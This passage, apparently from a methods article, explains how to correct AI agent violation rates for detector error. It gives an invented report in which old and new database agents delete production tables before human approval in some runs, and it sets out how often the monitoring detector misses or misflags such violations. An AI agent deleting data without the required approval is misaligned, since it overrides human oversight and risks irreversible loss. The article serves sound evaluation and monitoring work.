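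An evaluator comparing two agents also has to decide whether the detector's error rates for the two agents vary together. Lash and colleagues expect an instrument's sensitivity to be similar in both groups, so a high value in one group should usually go with a high value in the other. Drawing the two values independently would produce many unlikely combinations, such as 70% sensitivity for one agent and 100% for the other. Forcing the values to be equal would rule out differential error, which is often the main concern.

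*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) drew the sensitivity of stress diagnoses 20,000 times from a range of 75% to 95%. It treated false positives as unlikely because doctors make the diagnosis by set criteria, so it fixed specificity at 100%. An evaluator might similarly assume no false positives for a credential rule that code checks against file paths, but not for one that depends on a language model's reading of a file.

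The evaluator can also calculate which detector error rates would make a claim true. Suppose the claim is that the true violation rate is below 2%. If the measured rate is 3%, the claim holds only if the false positive rate is above 1.0% at 100% sensitivity, or above 1.6% at 70% sensitivity. If the measured rate is 1%, the claim holds as long as the detector catches more than half of all violations, whatever its false positive rate.

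This calculation doesn't estimate the true rate. *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum* (2026) used it on reports of drug side effects and states that it measured how fragile the result was, not how many cases went unrecorded. Lash and colleagues add that knowing which values would overturn a result can bias analysts' judgement of which values are plausible. Writing down the plausible ranges first reduces this risk.

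### A minimal report

Readers can check a violation rate if they know what the evaluator counted, what the detector flagged and what the reviewers found. The invented report below compares how often the new and old versions of the database agent violate the deletion rule, using 2,000 runs of each.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | No production table deleted before a human has approved: (not p) W q. One approval covers all later deletions. |
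| Predicates | p: code searches the database server's log for dropped tables. q: a language model reads the operator's messages (version and prompt attached). |
| Unit | Share of runs with at least one violation. The new agent deleted a table in 640 runs and the old one in 655. |
| Undecided runs | The verdict depended on a message that the detector labelled "unclear". These runs stay in the total. |
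| Validation sample | For each agent, all flagged and undecided runs, and 400 unflagged runs drawn at random. |
| Reference labels | Two reviewers judged each run without seeing the verdict or the agent's name. A third settled disagreements. |

The next table gives the counts for whole traces.

| Agent and verdict | Runs | Runs read | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, flagged | 120 | 120 | 36 |
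| New, not flagged | 1,860 | 400 | 2 |
| New, undecided | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Old, flagged | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Old, not flagged | 1,835 | 400 | 6 |
| Old, undecided | 15 | 15 | 2 |

For the new agent, the 2 violations in 400 unflagged runs scale up to about 9.3 in all 1,860. Adding the 36 flagged and 1 undecided gives 46.3 violations in 2,000 runs, or 2.3%. The last table gives the rates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The error rates leave out undecided runs.

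| | New agent | Old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violation rate | 6.0% (5.0% to 7.1%) | 7.5% (6.4% to 8.7%) |
| Trace sensitivity | 79% (51% to 97%) | 73% (55% to 88%) |
| Trace false positive rate | 4.3% (3.5% to 5.3%) | 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%) |
| Corrected violation rate | 2.3% (1.6% to 3.7%) | 5.2% (4.0% to 7.1%) |

The developer can claim that the new agent breaks the rule less often. The corrected difference is 2.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.9, while the measured difference of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The developer cannot claim a violation rate below 2%, because the interval for that rate extends to 3.7%. Most of the uncertainty on the upper side comes from the two missed violations.

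Readers who disagree with the evaluator can also use the counts to recalculate the rate. For example, someone who thinks the reviewers were too strict about approvals can recalculate it with fewer violations.

### How this compares with existing guidance

STARD is a standard reporting checklist for medical studies that compare a test with a reference. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended it with 18 new or modified items after consulting more than 240 people. The closest equivalent among AI evaluators is Fiedler's proposed seven-point checklist for results graded by language models. The table compares STARD-AI and Fiedler's checklist with the minimal report, taking the STARD-AI items from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

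| Minimal report | STARD-AI | Fiedler's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Property and predicates | test and reference standard, in enough detail to repeat | the quantity estimated |
| Table of counts | yes | no, but error rates with intervals |
| How the sample was drawn | consecutive, random or convenience | size, and whether the agents share it |
| Whether reviewers saw the verdict | yes | no |
| Undecided cases | yes | no |
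| Separate error rates per agent | only as part of general analyses of variability and bias | yes |
| Corrected rate | no | whether the result is corrected, and how |

STARD-AI covers studies of how accurate a test is, not how common a disease is, so it has no item for a corrected rate. It does have a useful item, missing from the minimal report, on whether the data match the population in which people will use the test. For an agent, that item would compare the evaluation tasks with ordinary work.

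A checklist doesn't ensure that researchers supply the information it lists. In one study's copy of the STARD-AI checklist, the entries for the intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and fairness are blank.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that separate sources of variation in benchmark scores. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks with fixed answer keys. These statistical models can help with the uncertainty from a limited set of tasks, but they do not correct for a detector that mislabels agent runs.

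The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers neither agent evaluations nor how to interpret results. It notes that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations, and for these it refers readers to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR, an independent evaluator.

### Should evaluators publish only the raw rate?

Evaluators have a reasonable case for publishing only the measured rate. Anyone with the same traces and detector can reproduce it, whereas a correction adds assumptions and lets the evaluator choose among methods. Lash and colleagues accept that bias analysis is not essential when a report describes its data without drawing wider conclusions.

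A correction can also make an estimate worse. Fiedler cites Greiner (2003), who showed that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected rate. For example, WildGuard's measured rate is nearly right when the true violation rate is 2%. A corrected estimate based on 2,000 traces, with 200 compliant and 50 violating calibration traces, would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the raw rate would usually be closer to the truth.

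But an evaluator needs information about the detector's errors to know that this is such a case. SpecGuard's measured rate for the same agent would be far too high, and a reader can't tell from either raw figure how far it is from 2%.

Safety evaluations usually do more than describe. Developers use them to compare versions and decide on releases, and Lash and colleagues recommend bias analysis for these uses. Researchers often skip it. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluations with language-model judges typically report a raw score without even a confidence interval.

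Evaluators can keep the advantages of the raw rate by publishing it with the counts and the corrected rate. If they have no validation sample, "flag rate" is a more accurate name than "violation rate", and a table of plausible true rates can replace the correction. Choosing the correction method before seeing the results prevents evaluators from picking the one that makes the agent look safest.
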